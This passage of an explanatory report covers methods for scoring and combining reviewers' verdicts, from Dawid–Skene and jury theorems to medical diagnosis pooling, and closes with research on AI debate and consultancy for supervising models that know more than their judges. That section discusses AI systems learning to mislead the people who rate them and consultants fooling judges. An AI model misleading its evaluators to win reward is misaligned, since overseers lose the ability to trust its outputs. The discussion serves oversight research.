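odds that the item is faulty = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.96

These odds correspond to a probability of 49%. A majority vote would pass the item, but the algorithm treats it as almost a toss-up.

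The algorithm estimates catch rates and false alarm rates separately, so a company can use it to calculate d′ without an answer key. The separate rates also help recover the right answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item, in which Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority voting 85.4%. When the simulated annotators' accuracy depended on the true answer, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%. Weighting each annotator's vote by a single reliability score did no better than majority voting in either case.

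### Similarity to other judges

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, proposed a simpler method: picking the people whose decisions are most similar to everyone else's. In the example above, Judge 1 agrees with the other two 70% of the time on average, Judge 2 68% and Judge 3 64%, so the method ranks them correctly. Kurvers and colleagues proved that, with independent errors and enough cases, this works whenever the other judges are right more than half the time on average. They then tested it on four datasets with known answers.

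| Task | Judges | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| World events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Good judges resembled one another, while poor judges made different mistakes. Similarity on 20 to 30 cases was enough to select people who did better than average on other cases. (Selecting a better group takes less data than measuring each member precisely.)

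The method can fail badly when errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of items are faulty, and that reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound items. Two such reviewers working independently will agree on about 81% of items. A reviewer who never flags anything will agree with each of them on about 87%, and so will look like the best of the group. Dawid–Skene would estimate that reviewer's catch rate as zero.

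Forecasters give probabilities, so their similarity to the crowd is a matter of distance. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, calculate the Brier score a forecaster would get under each possible outcome, then average these scores using the crowd's probabilities. In their example, someone gives a 15% chance that a dissertation will be finished by the end of 2022, and the crowd says 25%. The forecaster's Brier score would be 1.445 if the dissertation is finished by then and 0.045 if it isn't:

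proxy score = 0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395

Someone who copied the crowd's 25% would score 0.375, the best possible score. A forecaster who knows more than the crowd therefore gets a worse proxy score for using that knowledge. Proxy scores still predict real accuracy well (a correlation of 0.66), mostly because they identify people who make large errors. They are less useful for telling good forecasters from excellent ones.

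### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to pick an informed minority's answer over the majority's. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that turns out more popular than predicted.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. So "no" gets more votes than people predicted, and it is the right answer.

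The theory behind this compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the share who will say yes fall between 60% and 90%. If 60% then say yes, that is fewer than people predicted.

Across 490 questions, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals, but only by 14% on general knowledge. It also helped art professionals judge prices. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority got this right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and majority voting counted this shared knowledge many times over. Reviewers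 who know that most AI output is sound could likewise outvote the few who spot a fault.

People's predictions of how others will answer can also help to identify good judges. Prelec and colleagues proved that, under their model's assumptions, these predictions can be used to identify the people who assign the highest probability to the right answer. Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, found that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to forecast accurately themselves. An employer can score predictions of others' forecasts without waiting for events to resolve.

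### Scoring the raters behind RLHF

In the standard statistical model of RLHF, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on how much better that answer is, not on who the person is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Dawid–Skene to take the rater into account. Several people compare each pair of answers, A and B, and the algorithm estimates how often each rater says "A", "B" or "tie" when the truth is A, B or a tie. A rater's reliability score is the average of three probabilities: saying "A" when A is better, "B" when B is better and "tie" when neither is. Someone who guessed at random would score 0.33.

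MultiPref, one of the two datasets, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. Their average score was 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had rated too few comparisons for a stable estimate. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues grouped ratings by their position in the data and treated each of the six positions as one rater. Scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but each position may combine many people, so this isn't good evidence of how much individuals differ.

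A rater who always recognised the better answer but never called a tie would score only 0.67, so differences in reliability may also partly reflect people's thresholds for calling a tie.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the ordinary combined verdicts in the training data with the algorithm's, which raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, and dropped all the ties. They also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. If all raters are equally reliable, their formula gives a weight of 0.88 to a unanimous verdict, 0.59 to a three-to-one split and 0.50 to an even split.

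They tested this on two small language models with three training methods, and measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on automated benchmarks. Of the 36 win rates, 32 rose, and the other four fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with one training method, SimPO. Ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 had cut one model's win rate from 32% to 12%. The new method raised it to 26%, still below the original 32%.

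The weights seem to matter less than the new verdicts. In a test on one model, the win rate on the harder benchmark was:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary verdicts | 43.7% |
| Ordinary verdicts, with weights | 42.5% |
| New verdicts, no weights | 45.4% |
| New verdicts, with weights | 46.6% |

The new verdicts also remove many disputed comparisons, and a simpler rule that dropped the most divided ones might work just as well. Huang and colleagues tried removing ratings that raters had marked as unsure, and reached 45.2%. But this removed only 4% of ratings, so it didn't test the effect of dropping as many comparisons as the new verdicts do. Better benchmark results also don't show that the low-scoring raters were wrong. Where people disagree because of their values, the algorithm treats the minority's values as unreliability.

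### When most judges share a blind spot

Agreement is a sign of accuracy only if judges don't tend to make the same mistakes. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, argue that it is reasonable to infer competence from agreement when people's estimates are independent and unbiased. Kurvers and colleagues found that judges whose decisions were more similar to others' were more accurate only on cases where the majority was right.

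Consider the three judges again. They keep their accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on most items, but one item in ten is now misleading. Judge 1 always gets these items right and the other two always get them wrong. Judges 1 and 2 now agree on 66.6% of all items, Judges 1 and 3 on 59.4%, and Judges 2 and 3 on 65.8%. The agreement formula gives these results:

| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
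|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 91% | 72% |
| Judge 2 | 72% | 87% |
| Judge 3 | 63% | 71% |

Judge 1 is the best by 19 points but looks much worse than Judge 2 and barely better than Judge 3. Judge 2 also ranks first by decision similarity. A company that relied on either method would promote the wrong person, and might retrain the only judge who sees the errors the others miss.

Some labelling systems are designed to avoid dissent. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a method that predicts whether an annotator will disagree with the eventual majority, and uses the prediction to decide whether to cancel the assignment. In simulations, it removed 35% of repeat labels and still matched the majority's labels almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match). This saves money if the majority is right. But the test treats the majority vote as the truth, so it can't show whether the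 dissenters had noticed something that the majority missed.

One remedy is to look for groups of judges who make the same mistakes. Three judges are too few, because some set of accuracies will usually fit their three agreement rates exactly. Suppose a fourth judge is right on 80% of ordinary items and, like Judge 1, on all the misleading ones. Four judges can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, we can calculate 2a − 1 for both pairs, where a is the pair's agreement rate, and multiply the two values. If the judges' errors were independent, every split would give the same result. Here the results are about 0.04, 0.04 and 0.17. The mismatch shows that Judges 1 and 4 form one camp and Judges 2 and 3 another, but not which camp is right.

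*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists extensions of Dawid–Skene that allow for difficult items, groups of similar workers and correlated behaviour. Parisi and colleagues also analyse the case where some judges form a "cartel". These models can avoid treating agreement among like-minded judges as independent evidence, but they still need some assumption about whom to trust.

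Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer can help if the people who see an error also realise that others will miss it. Suppose that 30% of reviewers flag an item and correctly predict that 30% will do so, while the rest expect only 5% to flag it. The average prediction is 12.5%, so "faulty" is more popular than predicted and is chosen, even though most reviewers passed the item. But a minority with a shared false belief could win in the same way. The method also can't help when everyone misses the error, as all 12 experts did with the biology video in Dong and colleagues' study.

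A company can also have an expert thoroughly check some of the disagreements. In the altered example, Judge 1 disagrees with both of the others on about 20% of items, and is right on about 75% of those. If the expert checked 20 of them, Judge 1 would probably be right on about 15. If errors were independent, as in the original example, the expected number would be about ten. A small sample of these disagreements can provide strong evidence that the other two judges share a blind spot, as long as the expert doesn't share it.

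## Is it better to pick the best judge, weight the judges or pool them equally?

Once a company has some idea of how accurate its reviewers are, it has to decide whose verdicts to act on. It can send everything to its best reviewer, or it can have several people review each item and combine their verdicts, either counting them equally or giving more weight to the better reviewers. The right choice depends on how much the reviewers differ in accuracy, how often they make the same mistakes and how well the company knows which reviewers are more accurate.

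### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for equal votes dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every judge has the same chance, above 50%, of choosing the right one, and the judges' mistakes are independent. Then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties). If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time in a group of 5, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101.

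The reason is easiest to see when all the votes but one cancel out, so that the last vote decides. The probability that the verdict is wrong and two new judges overturn it is (1 − p)p², while the probability that it is right and they overturn it is p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above 50%, so the new judges correct more verdicts than they spoil.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a larger group can do worse if the new members are less accurate than the old ones. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two judges who are right 60% of the time lowers this to 86.9%, even though both are better than a coin toss.

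### Weighting votes by accuracy

In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to combine independent votes from unequal judges. Each vote should have this weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the natural logarithm of the judge's odds of being right. A vote from a judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by nine. The formula uses logarithms because the odds from independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add. A judge who guesses gets a weight of 0, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

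Take one judge who is right 90% of the time and four others who are less accurate.

| Rule | Four others right 65% of the time | Four others right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Simple majority | 84.2% | 92.8% |
| Weighted vote | 90.4% | 92.8% |

In the middle column, the best judge has a weight of 2.20 and each of the other four has 0.62. The four can outvote the best judge only when they all vote the other way (a combined weight of 2.48), so the weighted vote is only slightly more accurate than the best judge alone. A simple majority is almost 6 percentage points less accurate than the best judge because it lets the weaker judges overrule the best one too often.

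In the last column, the other judges each have a weight of 1.10, exactly half the best judge's. Here the simple majority beats the best judge and does as well as the weighted vote. The majority overtakes the best judge when the others' accuracy reaches about 71%.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013) note in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that Nitzan and Paroush's result assumes independent mistakes and two answers that are equally likely in advance. The second is easy to relax. If only 5% of items are faulty, the odds start at 1 to 19, which subtracts 2.94 from the total in favour of "faulty". A single flag from a judge who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item doesn't outweigh that.

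A judge whose catch rate and false alarm rate don't add up to 100% also needs two weights. A flag should count for ln(catch rate / false alarm rate), and a pass for ln((1 − catch rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)). For example, one judge might catch 80% of errors with a 30% false alarm rate, while a second, who flags less readily, catches 60% with a 10% false alarm rate. The second judge's flag has a weight of 1.79, against 0.98 for the first's, but the second judge's pass has a weight of only −0.81, against −1.25. A company that gave each judge a single weight would lose some of this information.

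### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry warns that votes aren't necessarily independent just because the voters don't influence one another. Reviewers who never meet may still have read the same guidelines, learned the same methods and seen the same misleading evidence, any of which can lead several of them to the same mistake.

For numerical judgments, such as scores for essays, a formula shows how much this matters. If each judge's error has a variance of σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), then for n judges:

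variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose each grader's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, and so a variance of 16. If the errors are independent, averaging 20 graders reduces the variance to 0.8. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 20 graders reduces it only to 5.4, about what three independent graders would achieve, and no number of graders can bring it below 4.8.

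Majority votes have a similar limit. Suppose 80% of items are ordinary and 20% are misleading, and each judge is right 90% of the time on the ordinary items but only 40% of the time on the misleading ones. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time, but because they tend to err on the same items, it is right only 86% of the time. A very large group does no better than one judge, because it gets every ordinary item right and every misleading one wrong.

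Accuracy in this example peaks at five judges. Mirta Galesic and her colleagues found something similar for decisions such as choosing the diagnosis that fits a patient's symptoms. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, groups of about five to seven randomly chosen people are likely to do better than larger ones.

AI judges are an extreme case, because a company can ask the same model for as many votes as it likes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly the errors in such votes are correlated. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Predictions of how accurate a jury of AI judges would be were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation. Mixing different models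 didn't make the errors independent. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that voting among small models added only 0.06% once accuracy was near 89%.

Verdicts from different human reviewers probably overlap less than repeated answers from one model. A company can reduce the overlap further by choosing people with different training, giving them different information or having them check items in different ways. It should also record their verdicts before they talk to one another. Discussion can spread useful knowledge, as it seems to have done in the Good Judgment Project's teams, but it makes later verdicts less independent.

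### How many flags are enough?

A majority vote treats missed errors and false alarms as equally important. Suppose three judges each catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound items, and that their mistakes are independent. The last two columns assume a batch of 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty.

| The company acts if | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
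| One judge, working alone, flags the item | 60% | 10% | 20 | 95 |
| All three flag it | 21.6% | 0.1% | 39 | 1 |
| At least two flag it | 64.8% | 2.8% | 18 | 27 |
| At least one flags it | 93.6% | 27.1% | 3 | 257 |

Compared with a single judge, a majority vote catches slightly more errors and raises far fewer false alarms. But it still misses more than a third of the errors, because two people have to notice each one. Acting on any single flag catches nearly all of them. In this batch, it prevents about 14 more misses than the majority rule but raises about 231 more false alarms, so it is the better rule if a miss does more than about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. One flag should probably be enough to trigger a closer look when reviewers are looking for signs that an AI could help someone build a weapon, but it shouldn't be enough when they are looking for clumsy phrasing.

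Changing the number of flags required is like changing a threshold, but adding judges also improves discrimination. A single judge here has a d′ of 1.5, while the group's d′, calculated from its rates, is about 2.3 under the majority rule and 2.1 when acting on any flag. The improvement would be smaller if the judges tended to miss the same errors.

Under the majority rule, a third judge can't change the result when the first two agree, so the company needs a third opinion only when they disagree. That happens on about 20% of the items in this batch, and the company could reserve these for its best reviewer. If that person catches 80% of errors with a 10% false alarm rate, and does equally well on disputed items, the team's catch rate rises to 74.4% while its false alarm rate stays at 2.8%.

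### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Medical researchers have tested these rules on real diagnoses. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 US radiologists. The radiologists had worked separately, and the researchers combined their verdicts afterwards in random groups of up to 15. They compared three rules:

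- **Majority:** recall the woman if more than half the group would.
- **Quorum:** recall her if the share who would do so reaches a set level, which should lie between the readers' average false alarm rate and their average catch rate.
- **Weighted quorum:** do the same, but weight each reader by the logarithm of their odds of being right.

The researchers tested the last two rules fairly by using half the mammograms to set the quorum and the weights, and the other half to measure accuracy. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority. Groups of nine readers already had most of the benefit of adding readers.

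On average, a single radiologist caught 76.2% of cancers and raised false alarms on 33.6% of healthy women. Depending on how many members had to flag a case, a group of five could catch 86.1% of cancers with about the same false alarm rate, or reduce false alarms to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers as a single radiologist.

These gains are large, but well short of what the readers would achieve if their mistakes were independent. In that case, a majority vote of five readers with these average rates could catch about 91% of cancers, with false alarms on only 21% of healthy women. The real readers must often have missed the same cancers or called back the same healthy women.

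Wolf and colleagues also found that groups did better on average than their best member. Kurvers and colleagues examined an important exception in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, groups beat their best member only if the members were about equally accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, it was better to rely on the best doctor. This was true whether groups of three and five took a majority vote or groups of two, three and five adopted their most confident member's diagnosis, according to *Are Five Docs Better than One for Diagnosis?* (2016), a news report on the study.

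The majority vote of three independent judges is right more often than the best judge alone if the other two judges' odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed the best judge's odds. For example, if the best judge is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and the other two are as accurate as each other, those two must each be right more than 67% of the time (odds of 2 to 1).

Kurvers and colleagues conclude that similar accuracy should be a key criterion for grouping doctors. Following this advice can reduce the number of correct diagnoses across a hospital, because a group can beat its best member and still be inaccurate. Suppose a hospital has three doctors who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If it groups similar doctors together, the majority votes are right 97% and 72% of the time, an average of 84.5%. If it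 puts two strong doctors and one weak one in the first group and the other three in the second, the majority votes are right 93% and 83% of the time, an average of 88%. The hospital gets more diagnoses right with the mixed groups, even though the second group is less accurate than its best member.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern as Kurvers and colleagues in X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. It recommends pooling when individual raters' accuracy is unknown, since a pooled verdict is at least more accurate than a typical rater's.

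Most other studies have used this easier comparison. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found that equally weighted votes were substantially more accurate than the average general practitioner. Seniority didn't reliably indicate who was right, and confidence was useful in only one of their two datasets. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that combining even two doctors' diagnoses was more accurate than relying on individual doctors. Groups of nonspecialists also outperformed single specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields, so a company that can't hire an expert reviewer may do better with several generalists than it expects.

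### Small groups of good judges

A company can average the judgments of a few people with the best records instead of relying on its single best judge or pooling everyone equally. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick tested this method with simulations and 90 existing datasets. Five judges were enough for very accurate results in a wide range of conditions. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll recommends the method for cases with perhaps 30 to 100 people whose past performance can be ranked.

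The variance formula helps to explain why this works. In an example with 25 unbiased graders, five are good (their errors have a standard deviation of 4 points) and 20 are weaker (8 points). The table gives the variance of the error, so lower is better.

| Score the company uses | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One good grader's | 16 | 16 |
| Average of the five good graders | 3.2 | 7.0 |
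| Average of all 25 | 2.2 | 17.1 |

If errors are independent, even the weaker graders help, because there are so many of them. Correlated errors make the number of graders less important and their skill more important. The full group then does slightly worse than one good grader, while the five good graders together do far better than either.

Choosing five graders also protects a company that is unsure who is best. Suppose its records are so unreliable that only three of the five graders it picks are good. With correlated errors, the average of all five has a variance of 14.3. A single grader with a 60% chance of being good would have an expected variance of 35.2.

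Metaculus's forecasting bots fit this pattern, since the best ten did far better as a team than all 274 together.

### Contribution weights

An individual's accuracy may not show how much they add to a group, since several accurate people may all know the same things. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore score forecasters by how much worse the group would be without them. For an event with two possible outcomes, their score for the group's average forecast is:

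score = 100 − 100 × (1 − average probability given to the actual outcome)²

A forecaster's contribution is the group's score with them minus its score without them, averaged over all the events they forecast. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 50% and 40%, and it happens. Their average is 60%, which scores 84. Without the first person, the average would be 45%, which scores about 70, so that person's contribution is about +14. The other two contribute about −4 and −7. If all three had said 90%, each would have had an excellent individual score but a contribution of zero.

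Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the rest by the size of their contributions. They tested this on 1,233 volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events and on 53 quarters of professionals' economic forecasts for the European Central Bank. The method beat the simple average in both tests, and in the first it also beat weighting each person by their own accuracy.

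These weights favour people who are right when most of the group is wrong. A company needs such people if most of its reviewers share a blind spot. But such cases may be few. The volunteers had forecast only about ten events each on average, and someone who disagrees with the group can be right by luck. The researchers limited their main comparisons to the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events.

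### The dispute over weights

Risk analysts have used Roger Cooke's method to combine expert opinion on volcanic eruptions and nuclear power. They test the experts on questions whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. The experts give ranges instead of single guesses, and they get more weight if their ranges are narrow but still contain the truth about as often as they should. An AI company could test its judges in a similar way by planting errors in the work they review.

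Budescu and Chen cite two comparisons, by Clemen and by Lin and Cheng, and report that Cooke's weights generally did better than both equal weights and the best expert. But they also note Soll and Larrick's objection that such weights tend to rely too heavily on a few individuals. This can produce extreme predictions. The weights may also be poor if the test questions differ from the real ones, and they can change with the choice of scoring rule. For a fair comparison, researchers have to test the weights on questions that weren't used to set them, because weights will look good on the questions they were fitted to.

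Forecasting researchers have a similar dispute. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, cite a proof that an equally weighted average varies less than one with weights fitted by ordinary regression. Equal weights may be slightly wrong, but they don't change with chance variation in the data. On the other side, Budescu and Chen point out that poor stock market analysts tend to make bolder predictions, which pull an equally weighted average towards the extremes.

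Several researchers now favour selecting judges as well as weighting them. When Hasan et al. (2024) compared ways of combining people's labels for images of skin lesions, the best algorithms selected top performers and weighted them by their accuracy on training cases. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite evidence that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than the method used to combine their forecasts. If so, a company should put more effort into recruiting and testing judges than into refining their weights.

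### When each approach wins

Weights that are optimal in theory can make the group less accurate if the company has to estimate them. Suppose five judges are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes. A simple majority is then right 89.6% of the time. The company doesn't know the judges are equally skilled, so it tests each one on ten cases. By luck, one gets nine right and the others get seven each. If the company puts these scores into Nitzan and Paroush's formula, only all four colleagues together can outvote the lucky judge, and the group's accuracy falls to 82.6%.

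The company could avoid this by shrinking the scores towards the average. If it adds 20 imaginary cases to each judge's record and counts each judge as right on 74% of them (the group's average), the estimates become 79% and 73%. The weights are then so similar that any three judges outvote the other two, as in a simple majority vote.

Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five to see how many test cases per person the formula needs to beat more cautious weights, equal to each person's observed accuracy minus 50%. It needed about 13 when they chose accuracies to make the difference between the two rules as large as possible, and about 60 when they drew accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. In the second simulation, a version of the formula that added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record beat both rules. Real reviewers differ less than these simulated experts,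 half of whom were worse than a coin toss, so a company would probably need longer records before unequal weights were worth using.

| Situation | Best approach |
|---|---|
| The judges are about equally accurate, or nobody knows who is better | Pool them equally |
| Long records show that one judge is far better than the rest | Use that judge alone, or reserve them for disputed items |
| Long records on similar items show clear differences among several judges | Weight the votes, after shrinking the estimates |
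| There are many judges, with records good enough for a rough ranking | Pool about five of the best equally |
| The judges tend to make the same mistakes | Add people with different knowledge or methods before adding more votes |

In every row, the company still has to choose how many flags are enough, according to the harm a miss would do.

Judges' records also go out of date. In Russell and colleagues' study, a reader with an excellent record missed nearly all the AI-written articles once a newer model wrote them, but a majority vote of the five readers, weighted equally, remained almost perfect.

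## What changes when the AI knows more than its judges?

In most of the studies so far, someone could check the judges' verdicts against an answer key, a biopsy or a later event. A developer has no such check when an AI answers a question that nobody at the company can answer. The judges then depend partly on information from the AI, and an AI rewarded according to their verdicts can learn to mislead them.

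### Debate and consultancy

Debate gives the judge a second AI with a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first AI objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to weigh these points, not think of them.

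Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, AI or human, argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions, but no opponent points out the consultant's omissions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters who can't tell true answers from false ones teach a model only to sound truthful.

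### Does debate amplify the judge?

Irving and Askell conjectured that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments that they could never have come up with, and can check them for consistency and against known facts. Even a biased judge may do well if they change their mind once a debater points out the bias. But if a judge readily accepts bad evidence for what they already believe, the best way to win is to supply it. Debate would then help judges above some level of ability and mislead those below it. (Irving and Askell call this level a threshold, but it has nothing to do with the threshold for flagging an item.)

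They described this model as "only intuition" and gave two ways it could fail. The middle range might be very wide, with no clear point at which debate starts to work. The skill required might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether most people are good enough judges.

The conjecture is hard to test because it concerns debaters who have learned to win. In an experiment with unpractised debaters, the honest ones might win only because nobody has yet worked out how to deceive the judges.

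### Experiments with human judges

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge, who had not, short passages that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, whereas human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time when they defended one. More skilled experts therefore seem to make consultancy worse and may make debate better.

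The judges in that study had almost no prior opinion about the stories. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) looked at people who start with a false belief. It reports five experiments with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technological developments. For example, a participant first said whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, then chose between a true and a false statement about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the statements and chose again.

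The table gives the share of correct choices. "Right belief" and "wrong belief" refer to the general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist.

| | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judges with the right belief | 47 people | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with the wrong belief | 45 people | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all single judges | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, all single judges | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
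| Weighted panels, mostly right belief | 36 panels | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Weighted panels, mostly wrong belief | 36 panels | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| Weighted panels, all | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal, so the starting figures don't measure how much the public knows. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. By the end it was 9 points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce with groups this small.

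People's changes of mind are better evidence for debate. After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and only 4 switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than debate produced.

Carro and colleagues formed the panels afterwards by grouping three people who had read the same debate, so the panels never met. They weighted each vote by the confidence that person had reported after reading the debate, not by the person's track record. Weighted voting got the right answer in 47 of the 72 panels, and a simple majority in 45.

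Voting explains only part of the gap between 57.6% and 65.3%. The panels drew on people from three experiments, not just the 92 single judges, and already scored higher before the debate. Individuals in those three experiments were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, which suggests that voting added roughly 4 to 7 points. Most of the panels' improvement came from the debate itself. People who discussed the question in small groups after the debate did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

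These results don't fit the amplifier conjecture neatly. People with the wrong belief were much worse judges before the debate, and debate helped them instead of misleading them further. But they still picked the false statement 56% of the time. With only 45 people, their true accuracy could be above or below 50%. If the 56% figure held up in a larger sample, an AI trained on their verdicts would get more reward, on average, for defending false statements than true ones. So debate can improve a judge who is still not good enough to train an AI.

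Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied prior beliefs about COVID-19, a more heated subject. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. GPT-4o argued about specific claims, such as that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness.

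| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. This doesn't test the amplifier conjecture, though, because the sceptics began only slightly less accurate than the others. In consultancy, when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept it only 49% of the time.

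All 68 people first took part in consultancies. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them to judge debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The chosen judges knew little more at the outset (63.2% right before the debates, against 61.4% before the consultancies), but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of debate's advantage could therefore come from better judges, which would suggest that selecting judges helps, but the experiment can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of debate.

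### Are some people better judges of debates?

The experiments by Carro and colleagues can't show how much judges differ in skill, because each person judged only one debate. Michael and colleagues had each person judge several. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates combined, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

Luck could explain some of this. If the two best judges heard 18 debates each, and every judge had an 84% chance of being right about a debate, each of the two would have had a 4% chance of a perfect record. Two perfect records therefore suggest skill, but the evidence is weaker because Michael and colleagues picked out this pair after seeing the results, as the best of up to 19 people.

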